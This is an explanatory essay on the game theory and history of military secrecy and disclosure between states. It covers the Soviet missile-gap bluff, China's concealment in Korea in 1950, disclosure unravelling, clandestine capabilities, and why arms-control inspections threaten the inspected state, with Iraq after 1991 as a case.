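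In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) showed that states can have reason to keep each other guessing about exactly how strong they are, even though this can lead to war. The result holds across a large class of models in which neither side has any private information at first. Both sides invest in military capacity, then bargain, and fight if the bargaining fails.

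For example, suppose a state's rival expects it to buy 100 tanks and offers terms just good enough to satisfy a state with that many. The state could secretly buy 50, save money and still get those terms. If the rival suspected this, it would offer less, and then buying 100 tanks and threatening to use them might be worthwhile after all. The state would have a reason to depart from any number its rival could predict, so it varies what it buys. Sometimes it will be well armed when its rival makes a low offer, and it will fight.

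Arlt describes a related model by Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli, in which two states choose low, medium or high levels of arms at the same time. War breaks out only if one state has chosen high and the other low. If both always chose high, there would be peace, but either could then save money by dropping to medium. In equilibrium, both vary their choices and accept some risk of war in return for spending less on weapons.

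This saving is a large part of secrecy's appeal to a weak state. *Strategic Ambiguity* calls the practice "deterrence by doubt" and finds that it can replace a costly weapons programme. Under some conditions, letting weak countries practise it reduces the spread of weapons and leaves both weak and strong countries better off. The doubt lasts only if some countries that have weapons keep quiet about them, since otherwise silence would show that a country had none.

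Doubt can also provoke an attack, as it helped to do in Iraq in 2003. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) studied military investments that would cause a large and rapid shift in power. If a rival can see such an investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace prevails. If the investment can go undetected, the state may be tempted to complete it in secret and present a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming. The pressing game leaves out this danger because it assumes that a rival loses nothing by waiting.

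### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tried a bluff of this kind between 1957 and 1961. In October 1957 it launched Sputnik I, the first artificial satellite, showing that it could build powerful rockets. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", a remark that Emery-Xu and colleagues date to the same month. They argue that Moscow wanted the United States to believe it was far behind, so that Washington would avoid an arms race and give in to Soviet demands.

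By Fearon's logic, Khrushchev's boast about the number of Soviet missiles should have had no effect by itself, because a country with no missiles could have made it too. But Sputnik, which was expensive and hard to fake, showed Americans that the Soviet Union could build large rockets. They could not see how many it was building, and Khrushchev used Sputnik to make his false claim about the number more believable.

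American estimates supported his claims. By 1957, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The Air Force would operate most of America's own missiles, so it had an interest in believing the worst. In Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), Gilpatric, who became deputy secretary of defense in 1961, explained that the estimates had been based on Soviet goals and plans rather than actual capabilities.

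The supposed gap became a political issue. Kennedy (1958), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, warned that American missiles would lag behind Soviet ones for a dangerous period, with the worst years probably between 1960 and 1964. He accepted that the United States would still be able to devastate the Soviet Union, but he worried that, because it would not strike first, it might not be able to use that power successfully after a Soviet attack.

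The missile gap in fact favoured the United States. In 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four, according to the figures that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite.

### How the bluff collapsed

In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from its Corona spy satellites, which could photograph far more Soviet territory than spy planes had. The first Soviet intercontinental missiles were enormous and needed large fixed launch pads served by railways, so hundreds of them would have been hard to miss. The photographs showed very few. In September 1961 American intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. That was still several times the figure of four, but far too low to support Khrushchev's claims.

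Gilpatric remembered the discovery coming earlier. He told the broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 he and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had concluded that the missile gap was "a hundred and 80 degrees off". They believed the United States was ahead in numbers, reliability and accuracy. McNamara said so at an informal meeting with reporters, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had campaigned on the gap. But Gilpatric was speaking about 25 years later, and the intelligence agencies did not settle on a low figure for Soviet missiles until September 1961.

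On 21 October 1961, Gilpatric announced the American advantage in a speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. Time's *Our Real Strength* reports that President Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech. Gilpatric said that even after a surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. He explained in an interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting that the speech was partly a response to the dispute over Western access to Berlin and was also connected to discussions with NATO allies.

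Soviet leaders already knew how few missiles they had. They learned from the speech that Washington knew it too, and was willing to say so in front of its allies. Khrushchev could check the part about his own forces, and it was right.

### Did exposure lead to the Cuban missile crisis?

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. Some historians think he did this partly because his bluff had been exposed. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, but plenty of shorter-range ones that could reach it from Cuba. The timing fits this explanation, since Khrushchev decided on the deployment in the spring of 1962, about seven months after Gilpatric's speech.

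Others think Khrushchev mainly wanted to protect Cuba, which US-backed Cuban exiles had invaded at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. His memoirs emphasise this motive, though they also mention that the missiles would have evened out the balance of power. He also resented the American missiles in Turkey and wanted a stronger position over Berlin.

The Soviet shortage would have given Khrushchev a reason to send the missiles even if nobody had exposed it. He knew about it before Gilpatric spoke, and the American build-up was making it worse. Exposure may have made the problem more urgent by preventing him from relying on appearances, but the timing alone cannot show that it did. Soviet records of officials discussing the speech while they planned the deployment would be much stronger evidence. Gilpatric told WGBH that he considered the deployment an important tactical step, not a major strategic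 move, and that it would complicate American dealings with NATO and over Berlin. His view is evidence of how Washington judged the missiles, but weak evidence of why Khrushchev sent them.

The deployment was also a second attempt to gain from secrecy, and it resembles the fait accompli that Debs and Monteiro describe. An American spy plane photographed the missile sites before they were finished. Kennedy's advisers first considered an air strike, and Gilpatric and McNamara looked for a less drastic alternative.

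### What the bluff gained and what it cost

The bluff gained the Soviet Union very little that lasted. In November 1958 Khrushchev demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin within six months, but they stayed. The bluff may have made American leaders more careful, but there is little sign that it prevented an attack. Even Kennedy, while warning about the missile gap, assumed that the United States would not strike first.

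The main drawback was that the United States built more missiles. The pressing game leaves out the option to arm, but it is easy to add. Suppose the rival can give up 1 to arm itself, which cuts its loss from pressing a strong state from 6 to 1, not counting the 1 it gave up. If it knows the state is weak, it has no reason to arm, because pressing earns 4 without new weapons and only 3 with them. If the state has a 0.5 chance of being strong, arming and then pressing earns 0.5 on average, which is better than holding back. The doubt that used to protect the weak state now gives its rival a reason to arm and then press.

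The American build-up partly fits this account. The United States tested its first intercontinental missile in 1958. By the Cuban crisis in October 1962 it had 170 of them, along with about 600 B-52 and 700 B-47 bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ingredients of Effective Deterrence*. By 1965 it had more than 1,000 of the missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the bluff backfired, and that the United States might not have raced if the Soviet Union had backed up its boasts with proof.

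But the dates suggest that the bluff was not the only cause. The United States had 40 missiles in 1961, so it added more than 95% of the eventual 1,000 after its leaders learned that they were ahead. The fear of a gap may have started the programmes and won them political support, but it cannot explain why Kennedy's government continued them. A rival in the simple game would have stopped arming once it knew the other side was weak. Real programmes are harder to stop, and American planners also had to consider how many missiles the Soviet Union might build later.

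Khrushchev also chose a poor subject for a bluff. He boasted about how many missiles he had, but satellites could soon check the number, and the United States was rich enough to outbuild him. In the 1970s, China was hiding the fact that most of its missile crews needed outside help to launch, which was much harder to detect in satellite photographs.

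## When secrecy fails the weaker side

Khrushchev's bluff failed once American satellites could photograph what he was hiding. Secrecy can also fail when a rival sees nothing, because the rival still has to guess what is hidden. It may conclude that the secretive state is weak and press it, or that the state is dangerous and arm or attack. A weak state that relies on secrecy needs its rival to be doubtful enough to hold back but not frightened enough to act.

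### How silence comes to mean weakness

In separate articles in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. They showed that if a seller could easily prove that a product is good, buyers should take a refusal to prove it as a sign that the product is bad. By the same reasoning, if a state could easily prove that it is strong but refuses to, its rivals should take the refusal as a sign that it is weak.

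Suppose that states come in five strengths, from 1 to 5, all equally common. Each can prove its strength at no cost, none can fake the proof, and each wants its rival to think it as strong as possible. If they all stay silent, the rival's best guess about any of them is the average, 3. This is how the silence unravels:

1. States of strength 4 and 5 do better by proving their strength than by passing for a 3, so they disclose.
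2. The rival now knows that a silent state is a 1, a 2 or a 3. The average falls to 2, so states of strength 3 disclose.
3. Only 1 and 2 are left, with an average of 1.5, so states of strength 2 disclose.
4. Silence now means a strength of 1.

The weakest state's rival knows exactly how strong it is, even though the state has revealed nothing. A rival that understands why stronger states disclose their forces doesn't have to wait for them to do so one by one. It can infer that a state is the weakest as soon as that state refuses to show its forces.

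In this example, every extra point of reputation is worth having. In the pressing game, by contrast, a strong state gains nothing by disclosing while enough other strong states stay silent. But if too many of them disclose for other reasons, such as impressing voters or selling weapons, the rival presses every state that is still silent. The remaining strong states then have to disclose to protect themselves, which exposes the weak ones. Some evidence of strength also comes out without a government deciding to disclose it, for example when a company releases an AI model.

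### What keeps silence ambiguous

Unravelling stops early if some strong states stay silent. Each row of the table changes one assumption in the five-strength example.

| Change to the example | States that disclose | Average strength of silent states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 1 |
| States of strength 5 cannot prove it | 3 and 4 | about 2.7 |
| Half the states at each strength have no proof to offer | 3, 4 and 5, if they have proof | about 2.6 |
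| Disclosure costs the equivalent of 2.5 points | None | 3 |

If the strongest states can't prove their strength, they stay in the silent group and raise its average. States of strength 2 then prefer to stay silent too. Training, morale and resolve are hard to prove, and even equipment can give the wrong impression. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, takes an example from the strategist Edward Luttwak. Soviet designers crowded missiles, guns and antennae onto the upper decks of their warships, while American ships carried missiles out of sight inside the hull, so the Soviet ships looked more formidable even though the American technology was far superior.

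A state may also have no proof to give. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a company can keep bad news to itself if investors are unsure whether it has any news at all. Similarly, a government that has not yet tested a new missile cannot show that it works. If rivals know that strong states are sometimes in this position, a state whose missile failed its test can conceal the failure by staying silent.

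Disclosure can hurt a state because the rival learns from it how to fight back. If disclosing lowers the state's payoff by 2.5 points, a state of strength 5 ends up with 2.5, less than the 3 it gets by staying silent. Whether real disclosures do that much harm depends on what the state has to show.

### When states reveal a secret weapon

A method of jamming the enemy's missiles may stop working once the enemy learns about it, whereas a new tank will still work. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls weapons and techniques that depend on secrecy "clandestine capabilities". The title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet machine will destroy all life on earth if anyone attacks the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. The machine fails to deter an attack because Moscow has not told anyone it exists.

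A state with a clandestine capability has to choose between keeping it useful in war and using it to influence a rival in peacetime. Green and Long (2019) argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it, so that losing it would matter less, and when they doubt that the adversary can respond with countermeasures.

Their 2017 essay gives an example at each extreme. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command systems. It had no obvious substitute, and the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so Washington kept it secret. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down the civilian airliner Korean Air Lines Flight 007, the Reagan administration exposed Moscow's false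 account of the incident by revealing that it had been listening to Soviet air defence crews. The United States had other ways to gather such information. Changing procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviet air defence forces, and they were likely to resist an overhaul.

According to Green and Long, the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully in the 1960s. Its leaders kept this secret because the Soviet Union might respond by building quieter boats. A spy ring eventually told Moscow, and the United States lost some of its tracking ability, which took years to recover.

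Other research supports parts of this account. Cote (2019), a specialist in submarine warfare, concluded that American missile submarines could survive while Soviet ones could not, particularly between 1960 and the mid-1970s. The Soviet Union had no truly quiet nuclear submarines until the mid-1980s, according to the introduction to an earlier history by Cote.

The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) reviewed public statements by American officials and other authoritative sources. It concluded that a reasonable analyst would have inferred from them that the US Navy meant to hunt Soviet missile submarines in a war. Announcing this intention gave away much less than explaining how the navy found the submarines would have. The statements are good evidence of what officials signalled, but not of its effect. The study suggested that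 Soviet leaders might have expected the threat anyway, because they would have done the same if they could.

Holmes objects that a state can both reveal and conceal, by showing what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long's earlier essay gives an example from the 1980s, when the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were a real threat while apparently feeding it false information about the technology. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. But stealth might have been too difficult to counter by then even without the deception, and the account relies partly on the recollections of a man who helped design it. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* also uses American aircraft, including the F-117 and the B-2 bomber, to compare ways of revealing a new capability.

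*Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) is an exchange about technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to other states. Diffusion is a separate danger from countermeasures because a rival that can't defend itself against a new weapon may still be able to copy it, and so may countries that were not the intended audience. A weaker state has particular reason to worry about copying if a single invention is its only advantage over a richer rival.

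These cases come almost entirely from the United States, which was usually the stronger side. A weaker state will often have good reason to conceal more, because it is less likely to have a substitute for its best weapon and its rival is more likely to have the money and engineers to counter it. This supports the claim that transparency favours the strong, but the reason has little to do with the size of a state's forces. A small state with several ways of doing the same job could reveal one and still rely on the others if a rival countered it.

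Strong states also conceal their best capabilities, so silence about a particular weapon is poor evidence of weakness. This secrecy may also lead a state that depends on hiding its forces to keep trusting its hiding places after its rival has learned to find them. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* argues that the United States tracked submarines and mobile missiles much more successfully than most analysts believed.

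### Strong states that pretend to be weak

*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) begins with the American decision to invade North Korea in 1950. By late September, US-led United Nations forces had routed the North Korean army, and Washington had to decide whether to stop at the 38th parallel or unify Korea by force. China threatened to intervene but made few visible preparations. It had not mobilised its economy or prepared Beijing for air raids, and it seemed to have sent only a token force across the border. American officials concluded that the risk of Chinese intervention was negligible.

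By late November China had moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea, but the American command estimated that it faced no more than about 70,000, against more than 440,000 of its own. The Chinese troops had marched by mountain roads and hidden during the day, and any unit that had to move in daylight was under orders to freeze if an aircraft appeared. On 24 November General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive that was supposed to get his soldiers home by Christmas, and the Chinese army shattered it.

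The Americans had applied the logic of unravelling. They reasoned that if China were really willing to fight, it would show its army to stop the advance without a war. Slantchev argues that China had a reason to hide its strength anyway, because a visible army would have been exposed to American air power and might have led Washington to put more effort into the war.

His model places this conflict in a single round of bargaining. One state, which may be strong or weak, demands a share of some prize. Its opponent either accepts the demand or rejects it and fights. If it rejects the demand, it can pay to mobilise more forces before fighting. A strong state wants to look strong while it bargains but weak if war comes.

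Suppose the prize is worth 100, war costs each side 5, and extra mobilisation costs the opponent 10. The state is equally likely to be strong or weak, with these chances of winning:

| | Opponent does not mobilise | Opponent mobilises |
|---|---|---|
| Strong state | 80% | 60% |
| Weak state | 20% | 15% |

The opponent benefits from mobilising only if the chance that it faces a strong state is more than one in three. In one equilibrium of this game, a weak state always demands 45, while a strong state demands 45 or 75 with equal probability. The opponent rejects a demand for 75 three times in four, and then mobilises before fighting. It rejects a demand for 45 half the time, and then fights without mobilising.

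The strong state expects 60 from either demand. Asking for 75 might win a better settlement, but usually leads to war against a prepared opponent. Asking for 45 gives up some of the prize, but the strong state has an 80% chance of winning the war if the opponent refuses. A modest demand does not prove weakness, because a third of the states that make it are strong.

Feints become less common in the model as surprise becomes more valuable. If mobilising cut the strong state's chance of winning to 50% instead of 60%, the opponent would mobilise even if there were only a one in five chance that it faced a strong state. The strong state would then make the modest demand only a quarter of the time, because it would have to ask for less to avoid suspicion.

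Korea fits the model only if China would have preferred to stop the Americans without fighting, as Slantchev believes. Some historians think Beijing wanted a war, in which case it would have had no reason to give a warning. Either way, strong states that pretend to be weak help weak states only if rivals take the possibility of a feint seriously, and American commanders did not. If China had really had only 70,000 troops in Korea, its silence would not have prevented MacArthur's offensive.

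### A rival that fears what it cannot see

A rival that takes silence as a sign of hidden strength may still build more weapons rather than hold back, as the United States did during the supposed missile gap. It may also attack before the hidden strength becomes too great, the danger that Debs and Monteiro studied.

Debs and Monteiro point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from weapons programmes, which a government can call off if it fears an attack. Earlier theories of preventive war often attributed shifts in power to economic growth, which isn't easily reversed.

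A simple game with invented numbers shows why it matters whether the rival can see such a programme. A state can spend 6 points to build new weapons. If it finishes them, it can use them to take 10 points from its rival. The rival can stop any programme by attacking first, but it loses 4 points by doing so. The state loses 20 points if it is attacked, whether or not it was building weapons.

If the rival can see a programme begin, it will attack immediately, because losing 4 is better than losing 10. The state knows this and builds nothing, so the rival has no reason to attack and both end up with 0.

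If the programme is invisible, this peaceful outcome is no longer stable. A state that felt sure of being left alone would build, and a rival that expected this would attack. But a state that felt sure it would face an attack would not waste 6 on weapons it could never finish. The only equilibrium leaves each side guessing. The state builds 40% of the time, so waiting costs the rival 4 on average, the same as attacking. The rival attacks 40% of the time, so building gains the state 6 on average, the same as it costs. The four possible outcomes then have these chances:

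| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| State builds weapons | 24% | 16% |
| State builds nothing | 36% | 24% |

In nearly a quarter of cases the rival attacks a state that has built nothing, the kind of mistake the United States made in Iraq in 2003. The state loses 8 on average and the rival loses 4, whereas both would have had 0 if the programme had been visible. The state can't prevent the attack by promising not to build, because a state that was building would make the same promise.

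Oliker, Stärk and colleagues (2023) write in *Truth or Dare* that a weaker country only harms itself by revealing its weaknesses. In this game, however, a state that has not armed would be safer if it could prove it, because its rival would attack only out of fear.

The result depends on how much the rival would lose by attacking. If an attack would lose it 12 instead of 4, the rival would rather lose the 10 than fight, and the state could build openly. Secrecy is dangerous for a state that is weak enough for its rival to attack with little loss but might soon become strong enough to threaten that rival.

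### When doubt deters an attack

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) sets out the model behind the idea that doubt about whether a country is armed can take the place of weapons. A small power may try to acquire advanced weapons, and then decides whether to let inspectors in. A big power, which already has such weapons, decides whether to attack. The model assumes that inspectors never make mistakes and cost very little, so the small power's main reason to refuse them is to keep the big power unsure whether it is armed.

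The leader of the big power may be a dove, who never attacks, a hawk, who attacks whether or not the small power has weapons, or an opportunist, who attacks only if it is unarmed. If inspections always reveal the truth, opportunists will attack an unarmed country, so the small power always tries to arm. If the big power cannot tell whether the small power is armed, some opportunists will not attack, and the small power has less need for weapons. By giving up inspections, the big power in effect promises not to attack every time the small power is unarmed.

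In this model, an armed small power keeps inspectors out because revealing its weapons might provoke an attack. There is a small chance that its leader is "crazy", for example willing to share weapons with terrorists, and inspectors cannot check for that. Seeing the weapons might convince the big power that he is. If a crazy leader with weapons did not make the big power more eager to attack, the only equilibrium would be full disclosure, as Grossman's unravelling argument predicts.

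Ambiguity may help the big power more than the small one. The following values, chosen for illustration, satisfy the model's conditions:

- The big power's gain from attacking an unarmed country is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. Attacking an armed one costs it 8 more.
- Leaving an armed neighbour alone costs the big power 1 if that country's leader is ordinary and 10 if he is dangerous. The chance that he is dangerous is 5%.
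- An attack costs the small power 10 if it is unarmed and 2 if it is armed. Trying to acquire weapons costs 2.6 and succeeds 80% of the time.

Solving the model with these values, and treating the cost of inspections as negligible, gives the following results.

| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an ordinary leader tries to arm | 100% | 37% |
| Chance that the small power has weapons | 80% | 32% |
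| Chance of an attack | 24% | 41% |
| Average result for an ordinary small power | −3.9 | −4.1 |

Ambiguity cuts the chance that the small power has weapons by more than half, and every type of big-power leader prefers it. But the small power does slightly worse, because attacks become more common. Some opportunists attack in the hope that it is unarmed, including some whom visible weapons would have deterred. With other parameter values, the small power gains from ambiguity too. Baliga and Sjöström found that the effect on the small power depends on how many opportunists are so mildly tempted to attack that doubt deters them, and how many are tempted enough to take the risk.

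Ambiguity can benefit every type of big-power leader only when weapons are neither too expensive nor too cheap. If they are so expensive that the small power would not try to acquire them even under full disclosure, the big power gains nothing by tolerating ambiguity. If they are very cheap, the small power will probably try to arm regardless of what its rival can see, and opportunists would rather know whether it has succeeded.

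Baliga and Sjöström also let the big power send a message first. A tough message is in effect a demand for inspections, and the small power responds by trying to arm and revealing any weapons it gets. A conciliatory message encourages the small power to arm less often and stay ambiguous about whether it has weapons. Hawkish big powers send the conciliatory message too, because they want their target unarmed. If hawks are too common relative to doves, the small power stops believing reassurance and arms anyway, so this equilibrium breaks down.

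### Why the two models disagree

Debs and Monteiro, like Baliga and Sjöström, study a state that may be arming in secret. Their models differ most in when the rival can attack.

| | Debs and Monteiro | Baliga and Sjöström |
|---|---|---|
| When the rival can attack | Before the new weapons shift the balance of power | After the attempt to acquire weapons has succeeded or failed |
| Main temptation to attack | Fear of the state's future strength | The chance to exploit its present weakness |
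| If the rival could see everything | The state does not arm, and the rival leaves it alone | An unarmed state risks attack, so it tries to arm |
| What doubt can do | Cause a preventive war | Deter an attack and reduce arming |

Suspicion that a state has a weapons programme gives its rival a reason to attack soon if the weapons are still unfinished, but a reason to be careful if they may already be usable. Baliga and Sjöström recognise that their model leaves out the period when a state has completed only some of the steps that a real programme requires and may be vulnerable to attack.

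The models also differ on what happens to a state that is openly unarmed. In Debs and Monteiro's model, that state is safe, so secrecy can only make things worse for it. In Baliga and Sjöström's, it is exposed to opportunists, so even the imperfect protection of secrecy may be worth having. A government deciding what to hide therefore needs to know whether its rival would leave it alone if it were plainly weak.

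Uncertainty about future power does not always make war more likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* presents a model in which states must use past and present capabilities to estimate how power will shift. It finds that earlier models, which assumed that states could foresee these shifts, predicted too much war. But the uncertainty in this model is about how fast each side will grow, and a rival may react much more strongly if it suspects a deliberate, hidden programme.

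### A test for secrecy

Secrecy strengthens a weak state only if its rival responds to uncertainty with caution and if strong states also stay silent, so that silence is not a sign of weakness. Oliker and colleagues make a similar point when they write that ambiguity can stabilise relations if states overestimate each other, but raises the risk of escalation if they think silence conceals weakness. Overestimation does not always protect the weaker state, however. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a rival that overestimates an unfinished programme may attack it.

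A state's silence is unlikely to reveal weakness if strong states keep the same kind of secret, or if strong states could not prove their strength without inviting countermeasures. A rival is more likely to be cautious if the hidden weapons might already be usable, if a mistaken attack would be disastrous, and if it can't cheaply protect itself by arming. The table applies these conditions to four secrets.

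| Secret | Does silence single out the weak? | Does doubt make the rival cautious? |
|---|---|---|
| Where a small nuclear power keeps its mobile missiles | No, because strong states hide theirs too | Probably, because one surviving missile could destroy a city |
| The size of the Chinese army in Korea in 1950 | It did in American eyes | No, the Americans advanced |
| The number of Soviet missiles, 1957–61 | No, because Sputnik made large numbers believable | Partly, but the United States also built more missiles |
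| An unfinished weapons programme | Not necessarily, because strong states hide theirs too | Often not, if an attack could still stop it |

The same secret can hurt the weaker side at one time and help it at another. A hidden weapons programme is most dangerous to its owner while a rival could still destroy it, and becomes safer once the weapons might be ready. During the dangerous period, a state that is building no weapons has a strong reason to prove it, unless the proof would also show an opportunistic rival how easy the state would be to attack.

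## Why inspections can threaten the state inspected

A state that is building no weapons can prove it by letting inspectors in. But inspectors looking for missiles also see the guards, the roads and the condition of the troops, and their government may use that knowledge against the state inspected. In 1951 the CIA studied proposals to count American and Soviet forces and noted that freer inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but raise the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, cite the CIA's report as early evidence of the transparency–security trade-off. They model the trade-off and argue that it is the main obstacle to agreements that would save both sides the cost of arming.

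### Who moves, and what monitoring changes

The model has two rival states, an inspector and a host. The inspector worries that the host might arm. Each round has up to four steps.

1. The inspector either acts against the host or offers it a share of whatever they are disputing. Acting could mean an invasion, air strikes, sanctions, support for a coup or an arms build-up, and it ends the game.
2. The host opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
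3. A host that accepts decides whether to spend money on arming. If the attempt succeeds, both sides know at once, and the inspector has to make better offers from then on.
4. If the attempt fails, the inspector may still detect it. Against a closed host it has only unilateral monitoring. Against an open one it also has inspections, overflights or declarations, so its chance of detection is higher.

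Monitoring in the model sometimes misses an attempt to arm but never reports one that did not happen.

Opening up to inspection can also weaken a state in a conflict, because the inspectors may include spies who recruit sources, help to organise a coup or note targets for an air strike. The model therefore assumes that openness can improve the inspector's prospects in a conflict and worsen the host's, but never the reverse.

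Without an agreement, the host arms and stays closed, and the inspector either tolerates this, arms in response, or attacks. Coe and Vaynman point out in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the host stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which the inspector expects anyway.

In an agreement, the host stops arming and the inspector gives it a larger share in return. The host has to open itself to inspection only if unilateral monitoring isn't good enough.

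### The least and the most that inspectors may see

An example with invented numbers shows when an agreement is possible. Suppose the two states dispute 100 points. In a conflict with a closed host, the inspector expects 70 and the host 20, and the fighting destroys the other 10. The host would expect 80 if it had new weapons. Each attempt to arm takes 0.5 points from the host and succeeds one time in ten.

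Cheating gives the host a 10% chance of gaining 60 points, which is worth 6, or 5.5 after the cost of the attempt. An agreement saves the 10 points that conflict would destroy, and the inspector can offer the host up to all 10 for complying. The host forfeits this reward if its attempt succeeds, because the agreement then ends, or if the attempt fails and the inspector detects it. If *d* is the chance of detection, the host complies when:

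10 × (0.1 + 0.9*d*) ≥ 5.5

This holds when *d* is at least 50%, a minimum that Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The requirement rises if the host can arm quickly or if new weapons would transform the balance of power. Limiting a country to 100 nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden bombs matter less when the country is already allowed 100.

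The security requirement also sets a maximum on openness. The host can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which earns it 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 − 0.5, or 25.5 on average. An agreement must give the host at least that much, so the inspector can get at most 74.5. If openness raises the inspector's expected payoff from a conflict above 74.5, no division of the 100 points satisfies both sides.

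Suppose unilateral monitoring detects cheating 20% of the time, so an agreement needs inspections. How much the inspections can safely reveal depends on how useful the information would be in a conflict.

| Inspector's gain in conflict from each extra 10 percentage points of detection | Minimum detection needed | Maximum the host can safely allow | Agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 50% | 65% | Possible between 50% and 65% |
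| 2 points | 50% | 42.5% | Impossible |

In the second row, inspectors who saw enough to reassure their government would also see enough to make an attack worthwhile. The table fixes the minimum at 50% for simplicity, but in the full model the minimum can rise as the inspector's prospects improve, which narrows the range further.

### A promise the inspector cannot make

If inspections revealed nothing useful in a conflict, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspected state would lose nothing by admitting as many inspectors as its rival wanted. Even if the inspected state could arm much faster than its rival could respond, an agreement with perfect monitoring would leave the rival no worse off than no agreement. The rival would see the arming at once and respond no more slowly than it would without an agreement.

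Inspections can threaten the host because the inspector cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns. Both sides would benefit if it could, but once the inspector knows where the targets are, nothing stops it from attacking them, and the host knows this in advance. Debs and Monteiro traced preventive war to arming that a rival cannot see. Coe and Vaynman add that a host could make its arming visible by allowing inspections, but refuses because it cannot trust the inspector not to use the information against it.

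The model also assumes that a state has already revealed any secret whose disclosure would help it. It therefore omits the benefit of inspections to a host that is stronger than it looks and has no other way to prove it, or to one that would be safer if its rival saw how weak it was.

### Secrets in the same building

How steeply the inspector's prospects rise depends partly on what other secrets are at the site. Coe and Vaynman call these secrets "colocated". They compare a ban on producing the nuclear material for bombs with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production takes place in a few large plants, which inspectors can visit without seeing much else. Making the weapons is a small activity that a state could hide at any of many military bases, so inspectors would have to enter them all.

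How much inspectors learn also depends on the type of state. They learn little that is new if civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on the country's problems. If the army owns the sites and also keeps the government in power, inspectors may learn about corruption, dissent in the ranks and the condition of other weapons.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) applies similar reasoning to 24 military technologies, classifying them by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armies and the civilian economy use them. Military uses that look civilian require closer inspection, and inspecting a widely used technology exposes more unrelated secrets. States failed to reach arms control agreements on almost every technology with both problems, such as drones and cyber weapons. Nuclear technology has mainly the first problem, and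 states have accepted intensive inspections of it.

An inspection's threat to a state depends partly on the state's relative strength, because the same information can do more damage to a weaker side in a conflict. In the earlier shelter example, learning where the missiles are could let an attacker destroy almost all of a small force but would make little difference against a large one, so a state with a small hidden force can safely reveal much less. But a weak state might safely open sites that hold no other secrets, and even a strong state might have a secret that would be too dangerous to expose.

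In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model so that both sides can arm and inspect. An agreement then fails if either side faces a severe trade-off, so a weak state's fears can block a deal that the stronger state could safely accept.

The theory has been tested on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars and the Cold War. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

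### Iraq and the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, handled the nuclear work, and a new body, UNSCOM, handled the rest. The Council's resolution linked relief from sanctions to disarmament and placed the burden of proof on Iraq, according to the Arms Control Association.

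At first, Iraq declared only part of its missile and chemical programmes and tried to hide its nuclear and biological ones, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion. When the inspections were more thorough than expected, Saddam Hussein ordered his son-in-law Hussein Kamil to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. Iraq did not document the destruction, which took place in July 1991, so it could not later prove that the weapons were gone. An adviser to Saddam thought the decision had done Iraq as much harm as the invasion of Kuwait.

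Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman argue that both sides would have been better off with a deal in which Iraq stayed disarmed, proved it and avoided sanctions and invasion. In their account, such a deal required more monitoring than Iraq could accept. Iraq had come very close to building a nuclear weapon before the 1991 Gulf War and still had its scientists, so it could have rearmed quickly. American intelligence had missed much of the earlier programme, and some of what Iraq kept hiding came to light only because Hussein Kamil fled to Jordan in August 1995 after a family quarrel.

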